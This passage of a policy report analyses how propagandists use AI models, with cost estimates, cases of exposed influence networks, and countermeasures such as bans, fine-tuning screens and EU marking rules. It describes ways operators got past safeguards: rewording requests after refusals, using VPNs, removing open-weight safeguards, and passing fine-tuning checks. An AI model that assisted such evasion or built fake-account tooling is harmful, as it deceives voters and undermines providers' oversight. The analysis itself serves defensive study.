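| 50% | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 (25 operators) |

Even if the operators spent half their time writing, fine-tuning would save only about 8% of the staff bill. Higher pay would not change the percentages, because the savings and the bill would rise in proportion. If 90% of an ordinary model's drafts were already usable and fine-tuning raised that to 95%, the saving in the middle row would fall to about $9,000, less than one operator's pay.

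A training run would still be worth its price in most of these cases, but the unit would hardly need AI feedback to afford it. Its own staff could judge 10,000 preference pairs, at a minute each, in 167 hours, which is about a month's work for one person, or $1,000 in pay.

Ordinary models help these units more than persuasion optimization does, particularly in foreign languages. A unit with no Italian speakers can now post in Italian, and automatic translation and monitoring may save more time than automatic writing does.

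Persuasion training could be worth more if the units moved from short posts to long private conversations. A person can hold only a few of those at once, so a model could replace far more labour. The UK experiments also found that models were initially most persuasive in conversation. Brett Goldstein expects propaganda to move this way, with a persona designed for each target. Neither the police reports nor the GoLaxy documents show a working system of this kind, and it would still need accounts that platforms don't remove and strangers willing to reply.

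## Influence for hire and Russian networks: text with and without an audience

The Chinese police units needed hundreds of staff to run their campaigns. A private firm can now produce large quantities of propaganda with a hosted model and sell it to whoever pays. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI exposed such sellers, along with Russian operators who already had their own channels. The sellers produced far more text than people seem to have read. The Russian operators reached more people by using popular accounts, broadcasters and real news outlets.

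### LKM Company's 70 news sites

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine cases of influence work done with Claude. In one, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake local news sites. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts posed as ordinary commenters. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, focusing on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

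Claude wrote some articles from scratch. For others, it rewrote a real journalist's story with a slant chosen for a particular country. It sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different readers, or added politics to a story that had none. Every prompt specified the same format, with a set length and three or four links to other pages, so software could publish the articles automatically. The links were meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

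The sites had no consistent politics, which is why Anthropic thinks clients were paying for the coverage. They generally took the Congolese government's side in its conflict with Rwanda, and Anthropic suspects a client had an interest there, but it couldn't identify one. Only 318 articles (3.6%) were about Congo. Much of the rest may have been filler to make the sites look like news outlets, as much of CopyCop's content was.

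Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and rated the operation Category Two. It says it stopped the network before the sites could build an audience, but they had some time to attract readers. LKM registered the domains in mid-2025, and the earliest bans in Anthropic's report date from December.

Automation also left traces. On 11 September 2025 several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The sites shared hosting, so investigators could connect them to one operator.

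### An election platform aimed at Malaysia

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It combined census data with millions of voter records to target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty.

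Much of Claude's work here was programming. It built the dashboards for running the accounts and wrote software that made new accounts look established before they joined a campaign. One setting controlled how many artificial views a politician's account would receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. Claude also rewrote news for the fake site and worked on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. It refused some of these requests, and the user then toned down the wording and kept building.

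Anthropic again found no sign of a real audience and rated the operation Category Two. The dashboards recorded millions of views or likes for one senior official, but these are the company's own figures, and artificial views don't come from readers. This operation also had less time than LKM's, since it registered the Malaysia Pulse domain only in May 2026.

Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased the volume of content and improved translation but didn't solve distribution. The BBS platform is a partial exception, because a model that can write software for managing a thousand accounts lowers the cost of distribution, although the accounts still need real followers. This saving comes from the model's ability to program, which training on political slant or persuasion would not improve.

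### Sharing the cost among clients

A seller can divide the cost of building its system among its clients. If the system costs *F* to build and *v* to adapt and run for each of *n* clients, the cost per client is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

If building it costs $50,000 and serving each client costs $5,000, a single client would have to cover $55,000, but ten clients would each cover $10,000. Ordinary marketing work can also help cover the cost. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Kenyan user generated batches of exactly 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister, and used the same template to advertise retail brands.

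Training a model is also a fixed cost, so a seller could spread it the same way. A persuasion-optimized model would suit this business best because it could serve clients on any side, while a slanted model serves only one. LKM could already switch sides between articles by changing the prompt, which costs even less than the adjustable rewards Gaebler and colleagues used to train several slants.

An audience is much harder to share among clients. Malaysian followers are of little use to a Brazilian client, and people who follow a site for its politics may leave if it changes sides. Most of the distribution cost therefore belongs in *v*, which stays the same however many clients the firm has. Clients who share a system also share the risk of exposure, since investigators who find one client's sites may find everyone else's.

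A seller can make money even if nobody reads its work. Clients may judge the service by the number of articles or by a dashboard that the seller controls, and neither measures real readership. This gives the seller a reason to keep producing cheap text that has no audience.

### Rybar: one prompt and six accounts

Rybar is a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the network, in a case it called "Fish Food". The users wrote posts in several languages for Rybar's accounts, and batches of short comments that appeared on accounts with no stated connection to Rybar.

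One prompt produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The table compares the most and least viewed.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 | about 2,600 |
| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 | about 725 |
| Views per 100 followers | 25 | 7 | about 3.6 |

OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably determined how many people saw each tweet. The ratios support this, because the difference in followers accounts for all but a factor of 3.6 of the difference in views. That remaining factor includes the effects of wording, timing and X's ranking system.

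This comparison was not controlled, since the tweets had different wording and the operators may have given the best ones to the biggest accounts. The follower counts are from 26 January 2026 and may have been different when the tweets were posted. Good writing may help an account gain followers, so it may matter more over several years than in a single tweet. Even so, the largest gain from persuasion training in the UK experiments was about 50%, far smaller than the 2,600-fold difference in views.

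The network also offered services for sale. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of these for unnamed clients: managed X and Telegram accounts, an investigative website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them. The same user worked on a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The user's most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

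OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these plans, so the budget shows only intended spending. The training run in the earlier cost ledger cost under $136, which would be about 0.02% of that budget. Most of the services on the list were ways of reaching people.

OpenAI placed the operation at the top of Category Three. Its posts spread widely on social media, but mainstream news outlets didn't pick them up.

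### State media and a radio station in Bangui

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. The same person amplified invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik, and an employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television.

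Staff in existing newsrooms used Claude as a kind of sub-editor. According to Anthropic, the operations with the widest real reach distributed their content through state media. This is plausible given the size of the broadcasters, but little direct measurement supports it. The only published view count for a matching text is about 2,000, for a Telegram post, and Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' work involved Claude. The model let each employee produce more, but the broadcasters already had an audience and would have filled their airtime without it.

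The operation in the Central African Republic used Radio Lengo Songo, a local station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and had it turn them into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, which succeeded Wagner's influence operations and is reportedly controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

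A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the account. The project's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traced invoices for both chatbots to Artur Tevosyan, one of Politology's main figures in the country. The SVR, a Russian intelligence service, had thus equipped its local operation with commercially available chatbots.

The expensive parts of the operation were probably its station, staff and contacts. The operators also got airtime for their material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because local news outlets carried its content.

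Claude also helped manage the station's employees. It wrote contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it wrote criteria for scoring journalists' articles. The operators then asked it which employees to keep.

### "Dark Clark" and its unwitting researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that relied even less on generated text. Its operators ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person, Mia Clark. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after her.

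The centre paid salaries to real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles. Much of this was original research by the employees, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

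Hiring people made the operation more expensive, and easier to expose because any of them could have become suspicious. The operators must have thought real research by local people was worth the expense and risk. The fake International Burke Institute, by contrast, had mostly copied its articles.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI usually didn't see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

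The operators also described a campaign in Peru in which they posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera, whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By their account, some schools sent back photographs of the events. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared. The account of the school events is less certain, because the operators exaggerated in some of their reports and took credit for things they hadn't done.

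Both Lautman and Bot Mutiny report that OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. Reactions from politicians and officials probably help explain the rating, but they don't show that the operation persuaded anyone. An official denial, for example, can bring a false story to more people and also convince them that it is false.

### The same operators in different channels

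Some operations posted on their own accounts and also placed articles in existing outlets. They are a useful comparison because the same people, with the same model, got different results:

| Operation | On social media | In existing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| "No Bell", Russian, aimed at Africa | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none | Articles on African news sites by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist |
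| "Trolling Stone", aimed at Argentina | Little impact | Articles on regional news sites |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian | Comments with few likes, views or replies | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers |

OpenAI placed the first two at the low end of Category Four because of the articles. The comparison isn't perfect, since a long article differs from a comment in more than where it appears, and not all of an outlet's followers will read a given article. But an operator can reach an outlet's audience by convincing one editor, and a model that writes fluent articles in the editor's language could make that easier. This is the most promising use for better writing in these cases, although OpenAI doesn't know how many pitches editors rejected.

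Generated video had mixed results. In an update on the "Stop News" operation, OpenAI reported that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them or that news outlets had cited them.

### What the providers can and can't see

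Anthropic and OpenAI see only how people use their models, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. Both companies also ban the users they catch, so some operations may have had small audiences partly because they lost access to the models early. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* offers some support from outside the model providers, finding that some operations that use AI rely on large quantities of low-quality content and get minimal engagement.

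The operators relied on prompts, and neither company describes any of them fine-tuning a model. Some saved their instructions in files and reused them for hundreds of sessions, which kept the model's messaging consistent without training. Prompting was therefore good enough for a wide range of clients and governments. Operators who trained their own open-weight model would not appear in these cases.

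### What better text is worth to each

For a small firm, the largest gain is in production. If a freelancer paid $20 an hour needs 45 minutes to rewrite an article, LKM's 8,913 articles would cost about $134,000. If a model writes each one for five cents and the freelancer spends five minutes checking it, the total is about $15,300, or under $450 without checking. The firm would also struggle to find writers for 20 languages, so the model lets it sell a service it probably couldn't have offered before.

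Fine-tuning would save much less. If it cut the checking time from five minutes to four, it would save about $3,000 before paying an engineer. It would save nothing if the firm published the articles unchecked.

An operator with a $600,000 budget might spend a tenth of it on writing. Based on the percentages in the earlier example using Musser's formula, an ordinary model would save $33,000 of that. Fine-tuning would save another $10,000, which is less than 2% of the budget. An operation like this would benefit only slightly from cheaper writing, but more persuasive writing could be worth more because people will see it.

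The tweets from the Rybar case can illustrate this. If their persuasiveness rose by the average gains from the UK experiments (6% for hosted models and 32% for Llama), that would be equivalent to this many extra views of the original text:

| Gain in persuasiveness | Tweet with 57 views | Tweet with 150,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 9,000 |
| 32% | 18 | 48,000 |

These figures are high estimates, because the gains come from conversations lasting several minutes and a tweet leaves much less room for argument. Whatever the true gain is, its value rises with audience size, so persuasion training is worth most to operators who already have large followings.

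## Account bans, model access and downloadable weights

Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts of the operators they exposed. A banned operator can open another account or download an open-weight model, so a ban is a small setback for a propagandist, but bans have some use. A provider can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are planning it, and what it learns can expose parts of the campaign that never used AI.

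Goldstein and colleagues group the possible countermeasures by the four things a propagandist needs:

| What the propagandist needs | Possible measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Train models to be more factual; restrict data collection or AI chips | Slanted text can be accurate, and capable models already exist |
| Access to it | Usage rules, limits on releasing models, protection against theft | Operators can use models that are already public |
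| A way to distribute text | Make users prove they are human; have platforms and AI companies share data | Operators can hire people to pass the checks, and encrypted apps hide posts |
| An audience that believes it | Media literacy campaigns; AI tools that help readers | People may also come to distrust accurate news |

More factual models could even help a propagandist, because readers may find their output more convincing. Restricting access has fewer such side effects, but it depends on companies acting together, because a company that turns away suspicious customers loses money and those customers can go to a competitor.

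### What the usage rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, fake news outlets, hidden sponsorship and networks of sites falsely presented as independent. It also bans building or selling tools for such campaigns, which covers firms like LKM Company and BBS. Another clause forbids planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to repeat, as Dougan hoped to do with CopyCop.

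Anthropic used to forbid all political campaigning and lobbying, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic later replaced its blanket restrictions with narrower ones on deceptive or disruptive uses. The new policy took effect in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025).

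OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still forbids using its services to produce messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a person reviews each message. Campaigns can use the services for internal work and to draft remarks that a person will deliver.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a candidate's speech | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mass texts to voters that disclose the use of AI | No general ban | Forbidden |
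| A candidate's own public chatbot | No general ban | Forbidden |
| Comments from invented voters | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI's rule restricts honest campaigns more. It would prohibit the kind of chatbot that texted voters in Wisconsin, even if voters were told who was paying for it. The rule adds little restriction on covert operators, since both companies already forbid the deception. But a provider can check scale more easily than honesty, because it can count messages in its own records but may have no way of knowing who is paying the user.

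### Seeing a campaign before it starts

The provider of a hosted model may see the request for a campaign plan, the drafts and the reports to superiors, while a social media platform first sees the campaign when the posts appear. The clearest example is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which a user asked ChatGPT to help design before it began.

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign, and the user still had access to the service about two weeks later. The public learned of the case in February 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered OpenAI's account of it. A model can refuse a request automatically, but someone still has to link that request to a real campaign.

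OpenAI's investigators traced AI-generated posts to the website of the International Burke Institute, although ChatGPT had not written the articles there. One of the operators had asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels and for regular summaries of what the channels posted. These small uses of AI pointed investigators to much of the rest of the network.

Providers can pass on what they find, as Anthropic does with authorities and other companies where it thinks this appropriate. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that AI companies could also store their models' outputs, so that a platform could ask whether a suspicious post came from one of their models. A propagandist could avoid an exact match by changing a few words, but investigators might still recognise hundreds of slightly altered posts. The drawback for honest users is that a company keeps their text and may compare it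 with what they publish.

Automatic enforcement seems to focus on dangers other than political persuasion. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains to developers who build on its models how the company rates requests for risk, sends warnings and eventually cuts off access. It names biological or chemical activity, not political activity, as grounds for blocking an individual. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers give each user an identifier. Without one, it is hard for OpenAI to distinguish a propagandist using another company's app from the app's other users.

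### Regional blocks and identity checks

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Burke Institute's operators used VPNs. The users described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also used VPNs and wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China. The blocks stopped neither group, though they do keep out ordinary people who obey the rules.

A provider could ask for more information before opening an account. Early users of GPT-3 had to describe what they wanted it for, but OpenAI dropped its waiting list after about 18 months. Goldstein and colleagues list other options, such as admitting only trusted institutions or reviewing anyone who generates an unusual amount of text. A volume limit might have caught LKM's thousands of articles but would have missed the single prompt behind Rybar's six tweets.

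Anthropic vets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences so that approved applicants can work with adjusted safeguards. For everyone else, its policy forbids evading a ban through another account. That rule is hard to enforce if the new account has a new name, email address and internet connection. A strict identity check would make evasion harder, but would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, including dissidents.

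### What a ban costs a propagandist

Musser estimated in 2023 that each time such monitoring leads to a ban, the operator loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, mostly on setting up a new account. At the Russian wages in the study, this averages $6.84 per ban.

An operator will switch away from a monitored model once bans cost more than the price difference between that model and the next best choice. That difference is therefore the most that monitoring can cost the operator.

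The earlier example of Musser's cost formula shows how much the next best option matters. Writing a post by hand costs $0.44, while generating and checking a draft costs $0.098. If 75% of the hosted model's drafts are usable, each usable post costs about $0.131. If a slightly worse open-weight model produces usable drafts 70% of the time, each usable post costs $0.14.

| If the operator's only alternative is | Most that bans can add per post | Over ten million posts | Operator switches if bans exceed |
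|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $0.31 | $3.1 million | one per 30 drafts |
| The open-weight model | $0.009 | $93,000 | one per 980 drafts |

The open-weight model removes about 97% of the cost that monitoring could impose. Musser's general result is similar. If the best open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one, and more than half of both models' drafts are usable, perfect monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. For models that are 75% and 70% reliable, Musser gives an average of $740,000 and a range of up to $3 million. The top of that range doesn't fit the paper's own formula, which gives less than $1 million even with the most expensive labour it considers.

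Stricter identity checks wouldn't change the maximum that bans can add to the cost of a post. If replacing an account cost $100 instead of $6.84, the operator would switch to the open-weight model after fewer bans, but that model would still cost only $0.009 more per post. Stricter checks could protect a provider's own service without doing much to reduce propaganda overall.

### Why some operators stay on hosted models

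Russian and Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, even though good open-weight models had been free to download for years. This doesn't fit the argument that operators should leave a monitored service as soon as bans become a nuisance, although CopyCop did move to its own server after it had trouble with access.

One explanation is that bans are too rare or cost operators too little to matter. Another is that the formula leaves out the effort of setting up a private model and the convenience of a hosted one that can do many jobs. A ban or a refusal could have more effect than the formula predicts on operators who value convenience, since some of them might give up on AI rather than learn to run a model themselves.

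The formula also leaves out exposure. The Burke Institute's operators risked their website and Telegram channels as well as their ChatGPT accounts. Suppose exposure destroys $5,000 worth of these assets. In the example, the hosted model saves only 0.7 cents per draft, so one exposure in about 700,000 drafts would cancel out the saving. A careful operator would have stopped using the hosted model long ago, and those who stayed may have underestimated the risk. But exposure isn't always so damaging. CopyCop has survived several public reports and a hack.

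Providers can't see the operators who left for private models, but those who stayed show that an open alternative doesn't make monitoring worthless.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning can see a customer's intentions more clearly. A single request for a conservative article could come from anyone, but thousands of training examples that all favour one party show what the customer wants the model to do. The company can inspect the examples before training and the model afterwards.

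OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories that a newly trained model must pass before the customer can use it. One category is "propaganda", defined as praise or assistance for an ideology that violates OpenAI's policies. This test might catch a model that praises a terrorist group, but the definition does not obviously cover ordinary party politics. None of the categories measures persuasiveness. Microsoft screens the training data and the finished model on its Azure service, and its sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence.

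Two of the research projects suggest that a political model could pass checks like these. Graham and colleagues' economics model, which expressed extreme views, was built on GPT-4.1, and the UK persuasion team's reward model was built on GPT-4o. Unless the researchers had special permission, both models passed the checks.

Screening can also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the service had rejected clean data without a useful explanation, and another that it could block a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. Nobody has verified these complaints, but a stricter political filter could easily cause the same problem for a newspaper or a political scientist.

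OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its schedule, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop all new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A reward model like the one in the UK experiments would then need a different base. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence of a policy against propaganda.

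Other companies still sell the service. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes preference fine-tuning on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. A customer whom Google refused would lose access to a stronger model than most people can run at home, but could still train a small open-weight model for about $30 in GPU time.

### The judge model

The provider of a judge model has a brief chance to notice a training project, because it can see the pairs of answers and the instruction to prefer, say, the one more favorable to a certain politician. Once the judge has labelled them, the developer can keep the labelled pairs and never contact the provider again.

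Anthropic forbids using its models' outputs to train another model without permission. A model's verdicts on which answer is better are outputs, so the rule appears to cover AI feedback whatever its political purpose. Enforcing it would be hard because researchers also ask models to compare answers when evaluating chatbots, and companies do so to check the quality of customer service. A provider that blocked every large batch of comparisons would lose a lot of legitimate business.

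A developer who wants only a political slant loses almost nothing if a provider refuses access. PoliTune's preference pairs came from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, so no provider needed to see them. The reward model is harder to replace when the aim is persuasion, since the UK team used a version of GPT-4o. A provider that blocked such a project could set a small group back considerably, although the human data would probably be a bigger obstacle.

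### Rented computing power

Cloud companies know who rents their GPUs and for how long, but they usually know less about what the GPUs are doing. Goldstein and colleagues note that a customer ordering a large amount of computing power could be training a language model or running a climate simulation. They discuss requiring companies to disclose large AI projects, or requiring customers to get approval for any project big enough to build an advanced model.

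Such rules would not affect cheap preference training. GPT-3's training cost about 150,000 times as much as the run in the earlier cost ledger, so a rule strict enough to cover another GPT-3 would still miss the small run. To detect it, a cloud company would have to question every student and start-up that rents a GPU for an afternoon, or inspect their private files.

A propagandist refused by one company could rent from another or buy a single GPU. Export controls on chips have the same limitation. The controls the United States placed on China in October 2022 could slow the training of future large models there, but a police unit needs very little hardware to adapt an existing one.

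### Releasing the weights

The developer of an open-weight model decides whether to release it, and could track downloads or limit them to approved people, but has no control over the model once people have downloaded it. Stanford HAI warns that people can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

The main argument for restricting releases is that a provider can correct a mistake in a hosted model the same day, but nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. Releasing a strong model also makes monitoring less effective for every hosted model, because banned users can switch to the released one.

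There are several ways to restrict a release without banning it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to study the risks. Goldstein and colleagues also mention safety reviews before publication, licences that limit how people use a model, and models that run only on particular hardware. A licence would do little against a covert operator, who is already breaking other rules. A developer that withholds a model also has to protect it from theft, or the restriction affects only honest users.

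Opponents of restricting downloadable weights argue that it would hinder research and concentrate power. Scientists have long relied on sharing their work, and OpenAI drew heavy criticism when it held back GPT-2 and then sold access to GPT-3. Much of the evidence about persuasive and slanted models comes from researchers who could train Llama, Mistral or Qwen themselves. If only a few companies controlled the models, outsiders would depend on those companies for evidence about their products. The companies would also gain power over competitors and over what people can write, and a company with a political slant could be a greater danger than a small propaganda firm.

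A more practical objection is that a propagandist can keep using models already released, such as Llama 3, however strict the rules for new ones become. Restrictions can therefore take away only the advantage that a future model has over the best one already public. They would also have to cover many countries, since DeepSeek and Qwen come from China.

For short posts, a new model has only a small advantage over an old one. If 90% of the old model's drafts are usable and the new one would raise this to 95%, withholding the new model would cost a propagandist about $57,000 over ten million posts. Imposing that cost is a weak reason to give up the benefits of open research. The case for restriction is stronger for abilities that existing open-weight models lack, such as running a whole campaign with little human help.

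### Testing for persuasion before release

Anthropic has begun to test whether its models can plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. It ran these tests before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in 2026. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. When the safeguards were removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic thought even these two would still need substantial human direction.

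The result without safeguards is more relevant to open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards. If a future open-weight model matched Opus 4.7, refusals would not prevent a determined operator from using this ability. But the tests measured whether the models could carry out the tasks, not whether a campaign would find an audience or change anyone's mind.

OpenAI has moved away from treating persuasion as a reason to delay a release. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for, included persuasion until April 2025. When OpenAI removed it, the company said it would deal with the risk through usage rules, guidance on model behaviour and investigations of misuse. Its usage rules on campaigning were still in place in September 2026. This approach suits ChatGPT, where OpenAI can enforce its rules, but the company also releases open-weight models,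 which it can't monitor.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. A model could shift survey responses by several points more than its predecessor and still be far below it.

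At the earlier estimate of about $1.50 per conversation, a developer could test a model's persuasiveness on 5,000 people for $7,500, so cost doesn't justify skipping the test. Deciding what result should stop a release is much harder. In the UK experiments, the ordinary update to GPT-4o increased persuasion more than deliberate training for persuasion did on average. A strict limit on persuasiveness could therefore block models that are just better at explaining things.

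## The EU marking duty, watermarks and detectors

Readers and platforms may be unable to tell that a model wrote a text once it is online. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark the text their systems produce, and some publishers to tell readers about it. The rules make honest uses of AI easier to recognise. They are much less useful against covert operators, who can run their own models and intend to deceive people. Fake accounts' behaviour can expose them even when their writing looks human.

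### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

The duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They fall on providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and on deployers, which use AI systems professionally. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the official text as amended in July 2026. These are the parts that matter for propaganda:

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
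|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | This is already obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Standard editing, or changes that leave the input substantially the same |
| Deployer that makes deepfake images, audio or video | Tell the audience | Lighter rules for obvious art and satire |
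| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it |

An AI-written article about an election could need both a provider's mark, which can be invisible, and a deployer's disclosure, which has to be plain to the reader.

If LKM Company, the French agency with about 70 fake news sites, published the same articles today, it would be a deployer based in the EU and would have to label any political news that nobody had properly reviewed. Its clients might not have this duty, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not count a company as a deployer if it commissions an advertisement without deciding how the agency uses AI.

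The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. An agency with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined up to €30,000. Under the earlier estimate, LKM saved about $119,000 by having a model write its articles and a freelancer check them.

### Translations, reviewed articles and private models

Some of the exceptions cover work that influence operations do. The Commission's guidelines count AI translation as a minor alteration, so the provider doesn't have to mark it. The provider does have to mark summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. An English translation of a Russian state media article could therefore go unmarked, but a version rewritten with a conservative slant would need a mark. This gap is sizeable because translation is one of the main things foreign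 operators use models for. The publisher may still have to label a translation that no person has reviewed.

The exception for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second model check the article isn't enough. A worker who skims a draft before posting it, as in Musser's cost formula, would not meet this standard either. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

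People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose it, even if they post the results on social media. This exemption doesn't cover paid commenters, because they are acting professionally. A bot that replies to people by itself must disclose that it is AI, but this rule doesn't apply if a person properly reviews and sends each reply.

Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from Article 50. A bare model isn't yet a system that someone can use, so the Commission only encourages its developers to build in some form of marking. A company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new version. A campaign group in the EU that turned a downloaded model into a partisan chatbot would therefore have to mark the chatbot's output itself.

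In principle the law also covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there, as well as foreign deployers who direct content at the EU. A Russian network that published French articles from a server in Moscow could be breaking it. But compliance would depend on the network choosing to mark its own propaganda, and European authorities would have trouble collecting a fine.

### The dates and the code of practice

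Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) stress that the delay covered only this duty, so publishers had to disclose AI text from August. Publishers don't have to label articles published before then, but they must label an article written in July and published in September.

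A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what it asks of providers:

- Most content needs at least two layers of machine-readable marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content).
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata.
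- Text of 200 tokens or less, roughly 150 words, needs no watermark.
- Providers must offer a detection tool, normally free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, the tools must work together well enough that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn.

The 200-token threshold excludes most social media posts. It had a technical reason, since the code's first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), warned that marking very short texts would reduce their quality. But several of the operations exposed in 2026, including Rybar's, mainly produced posts below the threshold.

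The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law in the EU and show in some other way that their marking is good enough.

It is too early to know how well companies comply. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the first of them, in Poland, began work only on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The EU's common technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

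### China and California

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to generated content, including text, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or seems to be, AI-generated, whereas the EU only encourages platforms to preserve the marks they receive. China's rules are aimed at services for its own public, so they are unlikely to hinder police units that post abroad.

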